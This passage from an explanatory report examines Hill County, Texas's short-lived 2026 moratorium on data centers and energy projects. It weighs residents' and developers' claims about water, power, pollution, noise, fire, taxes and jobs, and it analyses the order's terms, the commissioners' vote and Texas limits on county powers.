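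Trew's own interest was in the tax base. She said a data center could bring in a lot of property tax from a small area while the city recruited bigger employers elsewhere. A comparison on the City of Hillsboro's website puts the property tax on a typical data center at $24 million, against $3 million for a typical factory, but the factory would have 350 to 500 permanent jobs and the data center 50 to 80.

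### The last weeks before the vote

On April 30, an online petition appeared against a data center near Blum, in the north of the county. *Stop the Blum Data Center* (2026) asked for a halt to the project and for thorough study of the health risks before anyone built more data centers. It blamed an unnamed "tech giant", so it is hard to match to a known proposal. The petition gathered more than 1,000 signatures, but people outside the county could sign, and some signatures may have come after the vote.

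News reports from these months do not mention a countywide organization leading the campaign. The opponents near Waco had a website, a Facebook group, regular strategy meetings and a petition with about 3,000 signatures. Hill County residents mostly relied on speaking repeatedly at meetings. Their efforts did not reach everyone. KXXV's *Hill County residents react to $100 million lawsuit filed against county judge* (2026) quotes Brenda Ladd as saying, after the developer sued, "We're just now finding out about this!"

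Holcomb told The Texas Tribune that many developers had phoned him the night before the vote, some as late as 10 p.m., to ask him to reject the moratorium. The Tribune also reported that developers' representatives pleaded with the county and promised money for schools and roads. FOX 4's *North Texas county among first to attempt moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported that nobody at the meeting spoke in favor of data centers, so much of this lobbying may have happened in private.

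On May 12, residents filled the courtroom and lined the hallway outside, and public comments took nearly four hours. Lowell Williams, a third-generation rancher, said someone had offered $56,000 an acre for land across from his house. He feared that a data center there would ruin his plans for the future. Tim Lyness worried more about a company building a data center and later leaving. He wanted developers to pay for the cleanup in advance through a county-controlled bond, according to KXXV's *Hill County among the first in Texas to enact a temporary ban*.

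## What residents and developers claimed, and what the evidence shows

The moratorium order called for studies of roads, drainage, groundwater and emergency response during the pause, according to Lakelander. Residents also worried about noise, pollution and the loss of farmland, while developers promised jobs and tax revenue. Whether these concerns and promises prove right often depends on how a company designs its campus, especially the cooling.

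| Claim | What the evidence shows | Could a one-year county study have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A large data center will strain local water | True with evaporative cooling, mostly false with dry cooling | Yes, if developers shared their designs |
| Data centers will strain the grid and raise bills | Strain is likely at the high end of ERCOT's range; bills could go either way | No, the question covers the whole grid |
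| On-site gas plants will pollute the air | True, but the amount depends on the plant | A little; permit files should hold the main figures |
| Neighbors will suffer from noise | Plausible near a campus, less so two miles away | Yes |
| A fire could overwhelm volunteer departments | The hazard is real, though major fires are rare | Yes |
| The county will gain tax revenue | True without an abatement | Yes, within weeks |
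| The projects will bring jobs | Many during construction, few afterwards | Not much |
| Landowners will profit | True for those who complete a sale | No study needed |

### How data centers use water

Cooling usually has two stages. Inside the building, air or liquid carries heat away from the chips, and other equipment then releases it outdoors. The outdoor stage largely determines how much water the site consumes, according to *Water Use Requirements for Data Centers in Texas*, a white paper from COMPASS, a research consortium at the University of Texas at Austin.

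In evaporative cooling, some of the warm water in a cooling tower evaporates and carries heat away, so the operator has to keep adding more. Evaporation leaves salts behind, so the operator also regularly drains off some of the salty water. This drained water, called blowdown, makes up most of a data center's wastewater, according to *Thirsty Data* (2026), a presentation by Cook and Kinney for the nonprofit Houston Advanced Research Center (HARC).

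In closed-loop cooling, the same liquid circulates through sealed pipes, which the operator fills once and tops up occasionally. The term describes only the pipes, so it is useful to ask a developer how the heat leaves the site. If the loop passes its heat to a cooling tower, a lot of water still evaporates outside. A closed loop saves water only if the outdoor equipment is a dry cooler, which works like a car radiator, or a heat pump, which works like a refrigerator.

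COMPASS estimates that a cooling tower uses 0.46 to 0.66 gallons of water per kilowatt-hour. Computers drawing one megawatt use 24,000 kilowatt-hours a day, so cooling them takes about 11,000 to 16,000 gallons. A 1,000 MW campus would need 11 to 16 million gallons a day, or 4.0 to 5.8 billion gallons a year. The table applies the same arithmetic to other cooling methods, and its last column compares a year's use with the 1.49 billion gallons that state modeling allows for all groundwater pumping in Hill County.

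| Outdoor cooling method | Gallons per MW per day | 1,000 MW campus, million gallons per day | Share of Hill County's modeled groundwater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooling tower | 11,000–15,800 | 11–16 | 270–390% |
| Direct evaporation into the incoming air | 7,200–12,000 | 7–12 | 180–290% |
| Hybrid of evaporation and heat pump | 3,100–9,600 | 3–10 | 80–240% |
| Heat pump | 1,900–3,100 | 2–3 | 50–80% |
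| Dry cooling | 0–240 | 0–0.2 | 0–6% |

These are upper estimates because they assume 1,000 MW of computers at full power all year. A real campus uses some of its power for cooling and other equipment, and its computers do not always run at full capacity. Existing data centers also use water at much lower rates than those in the top rows. Cook and Kinney cite a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory average of about 95 gallons per megawatt-hour. At that rate, the campus would use 2.3 million gallons a day, a little over half of the county's modeled groundwater.

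COMPASS describes dry cooling as poorly suited to hot climates and densely packed computers, and an AI campus in central Texas has both. A rack of AI chips can draw 80 to 100 kilowatts, compared with 4 or 5 for a typical rack in 2010. But piping liquid directly to the chips makes dry cooling more practical, because the liquid can leave the chips hot enough for outdoor air to cool it. COMPASS reports that several data centers already use advanced chip cooling to avoid cooling towers.

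In Provident's plans for Hillsboro, switching from water cooling to air cooling cut its engineers' estimate of water use by at least half.

### Hill County's groundwater

The county's groundwater limit comes from the Prairielands Groundwater Conservation District's *Management Plan* (2019). The district covers Hill, Ellis, Johnson and Somervell counties and issues permits for certain wells. State modelers simulated increasing amounts of pumping until an aquifer's water level fell as far as local districts had agreed to accept. For Hill County, the result was 4,563 acre-feet (about 1.49 billion gallons) a year across five underground layers.

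This figure is a ceiling on pumping, not a measure of current use or spare supply. It has to cover household and livestock wells as well as towns and industry. The plan was meant to last five years, so newer figures may apply.

Residents were right that groundwater was already limited before any data center arrived. The Hosston, a deep layer of the Trinity Aquifer, accounts for 72 percent of the county's modeled groundwater. The plan allows its water level in Hill County to fall by an average of 337 feet over the 50 years from 2000, more than in any of the other three counties. Around Waco, levels in the Trinity have already dropped by as much as 400 feet.

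Three years before the moratorium, in The Lakelander's *County, PGCD team up on groundwater certifications* (2023), then county judge Justin Lewis called water a limiting factor for development. He said many local suppliers lacked either the pipes to serve new development or the water itself.

Public water supplies look less fragile than that might suggest. The Texas Water Development Board's *Hill County Water Supply Planning Information & Resources* (2024) summarizes a 2021 regional plan for a repeat of the worst drought on record. The plan projects no shortage through 2070 for Hillsboro, which uses water from Lake Aquilla, or for Hubbard, which draws on two lakes and the Trinity. No public system in the county reported being down to about 180 days of water between January 2016 and November 2023. But the smallest systems, which planners group together, would fall short by 26 percent in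 2020 and 35 percent in 2070. The plan predates the county's current data center proposals, so its projections are of little use for judging their effects.

The largest shortage in the plan is for power plants that use steam. Their projected demand is 4,120 acre-feet a year, almost as much as the county's entire modeled groundwater supply, and the plan shows no existing supply and no recommended way to meet it. The projection probably represents a plant that planners expected but nobody had built.

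A data center with its own gas plant could add to this problem. COMPASS found that Texas gas plants with a common type of cooling tower consumed an average of 0.86 gallons per kilowatt-hour in 2023. At that rate, a 600 MW plant running constantly would consume 4.5 billion gallons a year, more than twice the 2 billion gallons of rain Nexus hopes to capture. Nexus presumably plans to use equipment that needs much less water, possibly gas turbines without a steam stage.

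Nexus's rainwater plan is also most likely to fall short in a drought, when everyone else is short of water. If the campus used all 2 billion gallons and a drought halved the rainwater it collected, replacing the missing billion gallons from wells would take about two-thirds of the county's modeled groundwater. Treated wastewater from Hubbard would cover less than 4 percent of the shortfall. With dry cooling, however, 600 MW of computers would need at most about 53 million gallons a year, and the wastewater could provide most of that. Nexus calls its well a backup, but the effect on neighbors depends on how much the company is allowed to pump from it in a drought.

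### Water across Texas

Data centers use a small share of the water in Texas, but estimates of their use in 2025 differ widely. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that HARC put it at 25 billion gallons, or 0.4 percent of the state's total. COMPASS's model gives 43.5 billion gallons, or 0.75 percent. Both estimates include water used to generate electricity.

The forecasts are even further apart. UT Dallas' *The Connection* (2026) gives 29 to 161 billion gallons a year by 2030, in line with HARC's upper estimate, while COMPASS's average across its scenarios is 224 billion. For 2040, UT Austin News' *Data Centers Are Growing in Texas, But Big Questions Remain About Water* (2026) reports 3 to 9 percent of state water use, compared with about 7 percent for manufacturing now.

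The claims conflict partly because most operators don't publish detailed figures. COMPASS had no operator-reported data from individual Texas sites and relied on engineering calculations. State planning also lags, which HARC's *Texas data center boom could consume up to 161 billion gallons* (2026) calls a "blind spot". EnergyCapitalHTX reported that HARC doesn't expect data centers that opened in 2025 to enter the state water plan until 2032.

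The example 1,000 MW campus with a cooling tower would use less than 0.1 percent of the state's water but about three times Hill County's modeled groundwater. Residents could therefore be right to worry about their wells even if developers were right that the industry uses little water statewide.

A one-year study could have answered much of the local groundwater question. The state already had an aquifer model, so the county could have asked for a simulation that included the proposed wells. The main obstacle was getting developers to disclose their cooling designs and expected water use. The county also had indirect influence over groundwater, because its commissioners appoint two of the Prairielands district's eight directors.

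Other Texas bodies tested water claims without waiting a year. Hood County asked a developer to prove that it had a water supply and that its project would not harm local water quality, according to Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Officials Place Conditions on Data Center Plans*. Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Data Center Concept Plan* (2026) reported that, in a separate case there, a water utility's board voted unanimously not to serve a project on more than 560 acres. A refusal like that would matter less to Nexus, which has several water sources, than to a developer with no alternative.

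### The grid and electricity bills

ERCOT's estimates of data center demand in 2030 range from 22,000 to 78,000 MW, according to UT Dallas. Demand from all users on the ERCOT grid peaked at about 85,000 MW in August 2023. Meeting the low estimate would be a serious but manageable challenge, while meeting the high one would require almost doubling the grid's power supply within a few years. Many of the projects counted in the high estimate will probably never open.

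Project Aquila's 1,235 MW would be between 2 and 6 percent of the total. It could still require substantial new equipment nearby.

Dry cooling saves water at a data center but can increase its power use. COMPASS estimates that a site with cooling towers draws 1.1 to 1.35 times the power of its computers, while a dry-cooled site draws 1.6 to 1.9 times. For 1,000 MW of computers, the midpoints differ by 525 MW, nearly as much as the whole Nexus campus. The difference should be smaller with liquid-cooled chips, but power plants would still have to generate the extra electricity, and some use water to do it. Dry cooling in Hill County could therefore move some of the water use to communities near those plants.

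The effect on household bills is harder to predict. New demand raises wholesale prices if generation doesn't keep up, and ERCOT customers share the cost of high-voltage lines. But a large user that pays its full share of that cost can reduce the amount left for everyone else. The result depends on how fast companies build power plants and how state regulators divide the cost of the lines.

A county study could not have answered the question about electricity prices. A county pause could not have done much about those prices either, because Hill County residents would face much the same prices if a developer moved its project to another part of the ERCOT grid.

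Nexus said its own power plant would keep the campus from adding strain to the grid. That is true as long as the campus never draws power from the grid, even when the plant breaks down. The plant would also bring emissions to Hubbard.

### Air pollution

A 600 MW gas plant running constantly would emit roughly 2 to 3 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, depending on its efficiency, about as much as 400,000 to 600,000 typical American cars. Its neighbors would have more reason to worry about nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone, and fine particles, which can worsen heart and lung disease. Pollution controls can remove much of the nitrogen oxides. Backup diesel generators are dirtier per hour but should run much less often.

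At the February 2026 hearing, a Nexus representative said in response to residents' questions that the plant's emissions would be closely regulated at the federal level, according to The Lakelander. Regulation limits the pollution but doesn't eliminate it. What a family breathes at a particular house also depends on distance, wind and the height of the exhaust stacks, so it can't be determined from a permit alone.

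The most useful evidence should already be in the company's permit applications, where a plant's owner has to estimate its emissions. The county could have hired a specialist to review them in much less than a year. It could also have used the year to measure air quality near Hubbard before the plant opened, so that residents would have a baseline. The order's list of study subjects did not include air quality. Brassell did urge people to attend the state environmental regulator's public meetings on permits, where they could challenge the emissions estimates.

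### Noise

Nexus said it had surveyed the existing noise around its site and would keep the campus to 65 decibels or less, which it compared to normal conversation. That is a fair comparison for loudness, but data center fans usually run through the night, when people have stopped talking. The promise also means little without a measurement location, because a campus that produces 65 decibels at someone's bedroom window is much louder than one that produces 65 decibels beside a fan.

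Local governments often set noise limits of 65 decibels at the property line and 55 in quieter or residential areas, according to the National Association of Counties. If Nexus means 65 decibels at its property line, it has promised to meet the looser limit. The difference matters in farm country because most people hear a ten-decibel increase as roughly a doubling of loudness.

Sound from a compact source falls by about six decibels each time the distance doubles. If a campus produced 65 decibels at 500 feet, the level would be about 50 at half a mile and 38 at two miles. The World Health Organization's 2009 guidelines for Europe recommend keeping average night noise outside homes below 40 decibels, a level this example would reach at about 1.7 miles. Linda Polley's worry about people living perhaps two miles away was not absurd, but those living much closer have more reason for concern.

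Actual noise levels can be higher or lower than these numbers. Trees, soil and air absorb sound, while some weather carries it farther, and a large campus has many noise sources instead of one. Low-pitched hum travels well and passes through walls more easily than high-pitched noise, but the usual decibel scale gives it little weight. NACo says some ordinances now require testing on a second scale that captures it. Ordinances can also restrict routine tests of backup generators, which are often louder than the fans, to daylight hours.

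Long-term exposure to noise can disturb sleep, and studies have linked it to heart disease. Much of that research concerns traffic noise, which comes and goes, so it is an imperfect guide to the effects of a constant hum. The research supports taking night noise seriously, but it does not show that a data center two miles away will make anyone ill.

Noise would have been one of the easiest subjects for the county to study. Officials could have recorded normal sound levels at homes around each site for a full year, then used the developers' equipment lists to model how much those levels would change. They could also have taken measurements at the cryptocurrency mine in Hood County, where residents had complained of nuisances. The comparison would be rough, because a mine's cooling may be much louder or quieter than a new data center's.

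Measurements taken before construction would also have helped residents prove later how much the noise had changed. Texas law presumes that a noise is unreasonable only if it exceeds 85 decibels after an official warning, and a campus could be very disruptive without reaching that level.

### Fire

Speakers at the May 12 meeting warned about fires in places with only volunteer fire departments. The main hazards are large batteries, gas equipment and diesel stored for backup generators. A data center may have batteries even if the site has no separate battery energy storage system, because it needs power for the seconds or minutes before its generators start.

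When a damaged or faulty lithium-ion cell overheats, it can release flammable gas and heat the cells beside it until they fail too. This chain reaction, called thermal runaway, doesn't need outside air to continue. Water can cool the batteries but may not reach the burning cells, and a battery can reignite after the fire appears to be out. Firefighters sometimes let the battery burn while they protect nearby buildings.

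Major battery fires are rare, but they can affect people well beyond the site. In January 2025, a fire at a battery plant in Moss Landing, California, forced more than 1,000 people to leave their homes. That plant kept its batteries together in a large building. Many newer sites use separate outdoor containers, which make it harder for a fire to spread.

The evidence supports residents' concern about fire departments' preparation more than it supports any prediction that a major fire is likely. A small department may have few people available on a workday, and rural roads may have no hydrants. The Abbott fire department had already asked for training at energy sites but had not received it.

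The moratorium order included emergency response among the subjects to be studied, and a year was ample time for that. The county could have listed each department's equipment, volunteers, water sources and travel times, then compared them with what each project would need. Commissioners also supported hiring a county fire marshal to inspect and monitor new development, and they could hire one without stopping construction.

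### What an abatement does to county revenue

Developers were right that a data center can bring in a lot of property tax. How much the county receives depends on the project's taxable value, the tax rate and any abatement.

Suppose one of the first two Nexus buildings, each registered at a cost of $400 million, keeps that taxable value for ten years, and the county charges an illustrative rate, not its actual one, of 40 cents per $100 of value. Without an abatement, the county would collect $1.6 million a year. The table compares this case with abatements of 52 and 32 percent, Hill County's averages for its largest energy projects before and after 2022, and with the 100 percent abatement at which its data center negotiations once started.

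| Share of tax abated | County revenue per year | Revenue over ten years | Revenue given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $1.6 million | $16 million | None |
| 32 percent | $1.09 million | $10.9 million | $5.1 million |
| 52 percent | $0.77 million | $7.7 million | $8.3 million |
| 100 percent | None | None | $16 million |

The last column is a loss only if the company would have built without the abatement. If it would have gone elsewhere, a 32 percent abatement gains the county $10.9 million. On average, the abatement raises tax revenue only if the chance that the company would otherwise go elsewhere is above 32 percent. The same rule holds for any percentage, so a full abatement can't pay off in tax revenue within its ten years. A county would need another reason to grant one, such as a road agreement.

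Nexus went ahead without an abatement, which is good evidence that it didn't need one. At the assumed rate, its first two buildings would together bring the county $3.2 million a year.

The real figures could be quite different, because the taxable value may not match the construction cost and the computers inside could be worth more than the building. The computers also lose value quickly, so revenue could fall unless the company keeps replacing them. NACo expects data center owners to replace them and lists the growing tax base as a benefit. That is reasonable while demand for computing is strong, but a county would be unwise to count on that continuing for decades.

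Holcomb was only partly right that the state's 3.5 percent cap on revenue growth would leave the county with no extra money. The state's formula excludes new construction in the first year it is taxed, so the county can collect revenue from a new building on top of the 3.5 percent. After that, the building is part of the base, and the cap applies to later growth. This favors a county that plans ahead, because it can add revenue from each new building outside the cap only in that first year.

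Promises of money for schools need more caution. School taxes are usually the largest part of a Texas property tax bill, but the state reduces its aid as a district's taxable property grows. A district with a new data center keeps much less of the added operating revenue than the tax bill suggests. The district benefits more directly when the company's taxes help pay off school construction bonds, because that spreads the debt over a larger tax base.

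With a developer's estimates of building and equipment values, the county's tax office could have produced a useful forecast of tax revenue in a few weeks, so the county didn't need a year for that. The project's cost to the county in road repairs and emergency services is harder to estimate, and a study of roads and emergency response would have helped.

### Jobs

Nexus said at the February hearing that its campus would create around 2,500 construction jobs over several years. That is plausible for four large buildings and a power plant, but some of the workers will surely come from Waco or the Dallas-Fort Worth area, and the jobs will end when construction does.

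The company also promised permanent jobs, some for specialists who would have to move to Hubbard and others that local people could fill. The Lakelander's account of the hearing gives no number. At Hillsboro's estimate of 50 to 80 jobs for a typical data center, four buildings would provide perhaps 200 to 320, though jobs may not rise in proportion to the number of buildings. That would be a noticeable gain for Hubbard but would equal less than 1 percent of the county's population. NACo tells counties to expect "modest" numbers of good permanent jobs.

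On these figures, a $400 million building costs $5 million to $8 million per permanent job, before counting the computers. Data centers are therefore a better way to expand a tax base than to employ local people. In a study, the county could have asked operators elsewhere how many people they hired locally, but the answers would probably not have changed that conclusion.

### Land sales and the loss of farmland

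Landowners' gains are the best-supported benefit and the most concentrated, but they depend on a completed sale. Neighbors who don't sell aren't paid for the noise or the changed view. Some of their land may become more valuable to developers, while some may become harder to sell as a home.

Residents also objected to the loss of farmland. The sites near Hubbard, RCM Hill's tracts and the Abbott Land Holdings property cover about 3,070 acres, or 0.5 percent of the county's land. The share rises to about 0.6 percent if the earlier proposal near Abbott is counted as a separate project. That is too little to threaten farming across the county, although it excludes solar farms, power lines and unannounced projects. The countywide percentage hardly mattered to close neighbors such as John Gerik.

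## What the moratorium stopped, exempted and allowed

The order's full title was the "Hill County, Texas, Green Energy and Data Center Moratorium". RCM Hill attached a copy to its complaint as Exhibit A, but the version of the complaint posted online lacks the exhibit. The available sources for the order's terms are therefore the complaint itself and press accounts, of which Lakelander's report on the May 12 meeting is the fullest. They agree on the main terms but leave gaps in the definitions.

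| Term | What the order provided |
| --- | --- |
| Construction halted | New data centers over 1,000 square feet, large-scale battery storage, power generation and related infrastructure |
| Area | Unincorporated parts of Hill County |
| Exemptions | Existing projects, farming, and developments inside city limits |
| Length | Up to 12 months |
| Early end | When the court adopted new infrastructure and public safety standards |
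| Waiver (Section 4) | The court could let an individual project go ahead |
| Subjects to study | Roads, drainage, groundwater and emergency response |

### What the order halted

The order barred developers from starting construction. As far as the complaint shows, they could still buy land, commission surveys and negotiate with utilities.

Many reports mentioned only part of what the order covered. Bloomberg's story, republished by Insurance Journal (2026), describes a pause on data centers and energy storage, while Lee mentions data centers and power plants. The commissioners' agenda listed all three, as "large-scale industrial energy storage, power generation, and data processing construction activities". That wording seems broad enough to include solar and wind farms as well as gas plants, and the title's reference to green energy supports this reading. If so, the order also paused solar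 development for 23 days, which some residents had wanted in 2022.

The phrase "large-scale industrial" presumably excluded rooftop solar panels and home batteries. The limits of "related infrastructure" are less clear. A substation for a single data center would surely count, but a new power line serving many customers might not.

Other heavy industry could keep building. RCM Hill objected that the order placed the whole burden of the pause on data centers that had not started construction, although the county wanted to examine industrial development in general. The objection was reasonable for the road and drainage studies, since a large warehouse or cement plant can also damage roads and increase runoff. The county could have replied that it faced a rush of data centers specifically.

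### What the order exempted

According to FOX 7 Austin, the moratorium exempted projects already under construction. *People vs. Machines* (2026), a client alert from the law firm K&L Gates, says the pause applied to early-stage projects "not yet under active construction." Land contracts and deposits therefore did not make a project exempt. It would have been debatable whether the exemption covered a site where the developer had cleared the land but poured no concrete.

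The farming exemption probably mattered most for the power and battery clauses, which might otherwise have applied to a large farm's generators. The moratorium also exempted land inside cities, which left decisions about Provident's Hillsboro project to the city.

The order also did not apply to existing battery sites, so it did not address the risk of fires there. On May 26, a Blum resident told the court that the county already had 11 of these sites, The Lakelander reported. The resident asked whether the county's hazard plan covered battery fires and whether the county should adopt fire codes outside the cities.

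### The two ways out

The pause would have ended early if the commissioners had adopted new infrastructure and public safety standards. They could have replaced the temporary ban with permanent rules, but only rules that a Texas county had the power to adopt.

Without new standards, the pause could have lasted until about May 12, 2027. It would have covered most of the Texas Legislature's next regular session, which was due to run from January 12 to May 31 of that year, but would have expired about 19 days before the session ended. Most new Texas laws take effect in September, so even if the legislature had passed a law to help the county, the county would probably have been without protection for several months. A law can take effect immediately only if two-thirds of each chamber votes for it.

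The commissioners' June 4 agenda included national fire safety standards and a review checklist for data centers, according to The Lakelander's *Precinct 3 commissioners resignation on court agenda* (2026). Adopting both might have ended the moratorium under its early-expiry clause, but the court repealed the moratorium that day.

A developer could also seek a waiver under Section 4. Judging from the complaint, the developer had to show compliance with state and federal laws and offer measures to reduce the project's effects. The commissioners would then make findings and decide whether to grant the waiver.

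RCM Hill argued that Section 4 did not amount to a process. It said the section did not specify what developers had to submit, when they could expect an answer, what standard the court would apply, which laws they had to comply with or what measures would be enough. This is a litigant's description, and the complaint is inconsistent about whether the standards were vague or missing. If it is roughly accurate, a developer could have met every known requirement and still not known whether it would get a waiver.

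On May 12, Brassell said his message to developers who contacted him was "we don't want you here". Two weeks later, a resident urged the court to reject every waiver request until the studies were complete. Doing so could have made Section 4 useless for most of the year.

The court never ruled on a waiver. At the May 29 meeting, Brassell postponed the only known request and promised a new agenda with "much more clear language", according to KXXV's *Shockwaves across the state*. His promise concerned the agenda, not Section 4, so the delay does not prove RCM Hill's point.

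The Lakelander's accounts differ on who requested the waiver. In its preview of the June 4 meeting, The Lakelander named RCM Hill and described a data center on HCR 3106. After the meeting, it named Abbott Land Holdings and described a 270-acre site. The later report is probably right, because RCM Hill had just told a federal court that it did not need a waiver from an order it considered void, and its site was about three times as large. The preview mentions the waiver directly after the lawsuit, so the reporter may have confused the two companies. The companies may also be connected, since the 270 acres could be one of the four tracts in Project Aquila.

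### What the county planned to study

The order's four study subjects did not cover all of the commissioners' concerns. Holcomb also listed environmental effects, noise and light pollution in an email, according to FOX 7 Austin. The four subjects were closer to what Texas counties already handle, such as roads and drainage.

That may have been deliberate. According to RCM Hill, the order said the pause would promote public welfare on subjects where state law gave the county a duty, but it did not identify the law. Whoever drafted it seems to have understood that a county needs specific legal authority to act.

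The studies had made little visible progress when the pause ended. The Lakelander reported that on June 4 the commissioners were still expected to request proposals from engineering firms that could review heavy industrial projects. Hiring a firm could easily have taken another month or two, leaving perhaps nine or ten months for the studies.

### Enforcement without building permits

A local government usually enforces a construction pause by refusing to issue permits. A draft order prepared for the Hood County Commissioners Court (2026) would have halted applications for industrial concept plans, site development plans and permits. Because Hood County had a permit system, its staff could have enforced the pause by not processing those applications, but the commissioners rejected it.

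Hill County had no building permits to withhold, so it had to find out that someone was building before it could enforce the moratorium. A campus of several hundred acres would be hard to miss, and the state registry that lists the Nexus buildings could have given some warning, but a small building on a back road might have gone unnoticed.

The county could have withheld septic system permits, the only kind Brassell's letter mentioned. But that would have affected only sites that needed a septic system, and a developer with a properly designed one would have had a strong case for approval.

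Otherwise, the county would probably have had to ask a judge to order the builder to stop, and the judge would have asked what gave the county the power to impose the pause. Holmes, the county attorney, had already said publicly that he did not think the county had that power, so it might have needed another lawyer to argue the case. Neither the complaint nor the press reports mention a fine for ignoring the order.

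The order could still work without a court case, because lenders, tenants and utilities might avoid a project that the county had declared off limits. To prevent this, RCM Hill asked the federal court to stop the county from telling the grid operator, utilities, investors or lenders that the moratorium was valid. RCM Hill also said the county had stated that it intended to enforce the order, though no report describes an attempt to do so.

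### Three examples

The first building at the Nexus campus, near Hubbard, was exempt because construction had begun, but it was less clear whether the rest of the campus was exempt. If the county had considered each structure separately, it could have tried to stop any that Nexus had not started. The power plant would have been the most important of these, since the campus was to run without grid electricity.

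RCM Hill had not started construction on Project Aquila, so it needed a waiver before it could build. The order did not stop the company from buying the land, but it had little reason to spend more than $80 million on a site it could not use. It is unclear whether RCM Hill would have broken ground within the year even without the order. The more immediate danger was that the company could lose its place in ERCOT's Batch Zero study.

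A new 1,200-square-foot data center outside a city would have needed a waiver, even though the first Nexus building is more than 400 times as large. The threshold was low enough to cover a small equipment building for a rural internet company. Much would have depended on what counted as a data center and how the county measured it. If cooling and electrical equipment took up a quarter of the building, the computer room would be only 900 square feet, and a county that counted only that room would have let the project proceed.

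A threshold based on power would have fitted the county's concerns better. Floor area is a poor guide to water use or noise, and a developer can put far more computing into the same space than a decade ago. But a county without technical staff can check floor area more easily than power.

### The May 12 meeting

The commissioners took up the order after nearly four hours of public comment. FOX 7 Austin reported that one speaker predicted the data centers would be obsolete in ten years and asked what would happen then. Lowell Williams, the rancher, told KXXV that contamination, industrial waste, and noise and light pollution were "all statistically proven" threats. His claim overstates the evidence, especially for a data center nobody had designed yet. Developers' representatives asked the court to reject the pause, but neither they nor the previous night's callers changed Holcomb's mind.

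Brassell said he had struggled to balance property rights with his concerns about the county's future. He also wanted to correct the impression that he supported bringing data centers to the county.

After Hawkins questioned whether the moratorium was legal, Holmes advised the court that it lacked the authority to adopt one. He had already given Brassell the same advice. According to Lakelander, Holmes cited a Texas attorney general's opinion on solar farms, which he called "very analogous", and a letter from State Senator Paul Bettencourt about Hood County. He added that state law gives cities, but not counties, a limited power to adopt moratoriums. He said cities could impose only two three-month pauses, which together would be half as long as the moratorium Hill County was attempting.

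Holmes expected lawsuits from several developers and possibly from the attorney general. He told the commissioners they were "damned if you do and damned if you don't". One developer, RCM Hill, sued 15 days later.

### The remarks about illegality

Only RCM Hill's complaint quotes the bluntest remarks from the meeting. In its account, Brassell said "it's illegal", and Hawkins replied, "we're not against doin' it", but said he wanted to do it "the right way". Holcomb answered that "there's no right way to do it" because "it's against the law", and Hawkins replied, "exactly". Holcomb also said, "we're out over our skis here."

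One member then asked Holmes whether the court could revise the order to make it legal. Holmes replied, "You can revise it however you want," wording that also comes only from the complaint. He added that he did not believe the court had the authority to enact the order.

RCM Hill's lawyers appear to have worked from a recording and noted where Holmes's words were garbled. They would also have been foolish to invent quotations from a public meeting. But they chose short excerpts that helped their case and left out the rest of Brassell's sentence. He may have been giving his own opinion or repeating Holmes's advice. Lakelander's report independently confirms that Holmes and Hawkins doubted the order's legality, so there is little reason to doubt the general course of the discussion, though this doesn't show that the officials were right about the law.

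### How the members voted

| Member | Vote | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jim Holcomb, Precinct 1 | Yes | Public health and safety; time for studies |
| Larry Crumpton, Precinct 2 | Yes | None reported from the meeting |
| Scotty Hawkins, Precinct 3 | No | Wanted to stop data centers but thought the order was illegal |
| Martin Lake, Precinct 4 | No | None reported from the meeting |
| Shane Brassell, county judge | Yes, breaking the tie | Time for studies; no other way to respond to residents; pressure on the state |

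Brassell, who cast the deciding vote, told The Texas Tribune that the pause would give officials time to study data centers before more projects went ahead. At the meeting, he called the vote "a shot across the bow" meant to persuade the state to regulate data centers or let counties do it. Two days later, he told Lee that his constituents were "literally begging for help" and that he had "no other mechanism but this".

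He also denied trying to break the law, but he knew the order might not survive a challenge. He and at least two commissioners expected lawsuits, and he told the Tribune that many other county judges had been waiting for someone else to go first.

RCM Hill called the order a pretext for stopping data centers by any available means. Brassell's statement that he did not want them in the county gives that accusation some support. He later told Goldenstein that officials "would have loved" to stop every project, but that the moratorium had not done so. The exemptions and the one-year limit back up his account of what the order did.

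## Whether a Texas county may pause construction

No court ruled on whether Hill County had the power to pause construction. Under the test Texas courts apply to counties, it very probably did not have that power. A county can do only what the state constitution or a statute allows, expressly or by necessary implication. If there is reasonable doubt that a power exists, courts rule that the county does not have it.

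A county act that exceeds the county's legal authority is ultra vires and has no legal force, however good the reasons for it. A judge could have shared residents' concerns about water, noise and fire and still struck down the order.

### The test for county powers

Article V, section 18 of the Texas Constitution directs a commissioners court to "exercise such powers and jurisdiction over all county business, as is conferred" by the constitution and state law. The words "as is conferred" limit that authority. In the Texas Supreme Court's *Canales v. Laughlin* (1948), Justice Hart wrote that the constitution gives commissioners courts no "general authority over the county business". Each action they take needs a legal basis in the constitution or a statute.

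The Canales case began with a vote much like Hill County's. In February 1948 the commissioners of Jim Wells County split two to two over a plan to run the county's roads as a single system, and the county judge broke the tie in favor of the plan. It created a new official to supervise the roads, with broad powers to hire, fire and approve purchases. Gus Canales, a commissioner who had voted no, sued along with nine taxpayers.

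Texas law already let counties hire people to supervise roads, but a road superintendent could earn no more than $1,000 a year, and voters had to approve a county engineer with powers as broad as the new official's. Jim Wells County was paying the new official $4,680 a year and had held no election. The court voided the job but let the county run its roads as one system, because the road statutes supported that. A judge could have split Hill County's order in the same way, by allowing the studies and striking down the halt on construction.

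Justice Hart relied partly on *Foster v. City of Waco* (1923), a case about a cemetery purchase. Waco had agreed to buy 200 acres of cemetery land for $50,000, with $5,000 in cash and the rest in nine annual notes. Its charter let it buy cemeteries but did not mention such notes. An appeals court held that the power to buy the land implied the power to issue them. Chief Justice Cureton disagreed because the city could have paid from current revenue, run a limited deficit or asked voters to approve bonds.

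For a county, the test that comes from Cureton's opinion works like this:

1. If the constitution or a statute grants the power in express words, the county has it.
2. If not, the county must show that one of its express powers necessarily implies the new one. The implied power has to be indispensable, so that the express power would be "nugatory", or useless, without it. Convenience is not enough.
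3. If any "fair, reasonable, substantial doubt" remains, the court denies the power.

Foster concerned a city. Texas cities with home-rule charters, which local voters adopt, now have broad powers unless state law takes them away. Counties don't have these broad powers, and the Texas Supreme Court applied the strict test to a county official in *The State of Texas v. Chris Hollins* (2020), usually called State v. Hollins.

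During the COVID-19 pandemic, Harris County clerk Chris Hollins planned to send an application for a mail ballot to every registered voter under 65, though only a fraction of them could legally vote by mail. The court rejected his argument that his duty to "conduct the early voting" implied the power to send the forms. No Texas election official had ever done this, so the justices concluded that nobody could have considered it indispensable. Hollins had also not explained why the pandemic made the usual practice of sending forms on request inadequate.

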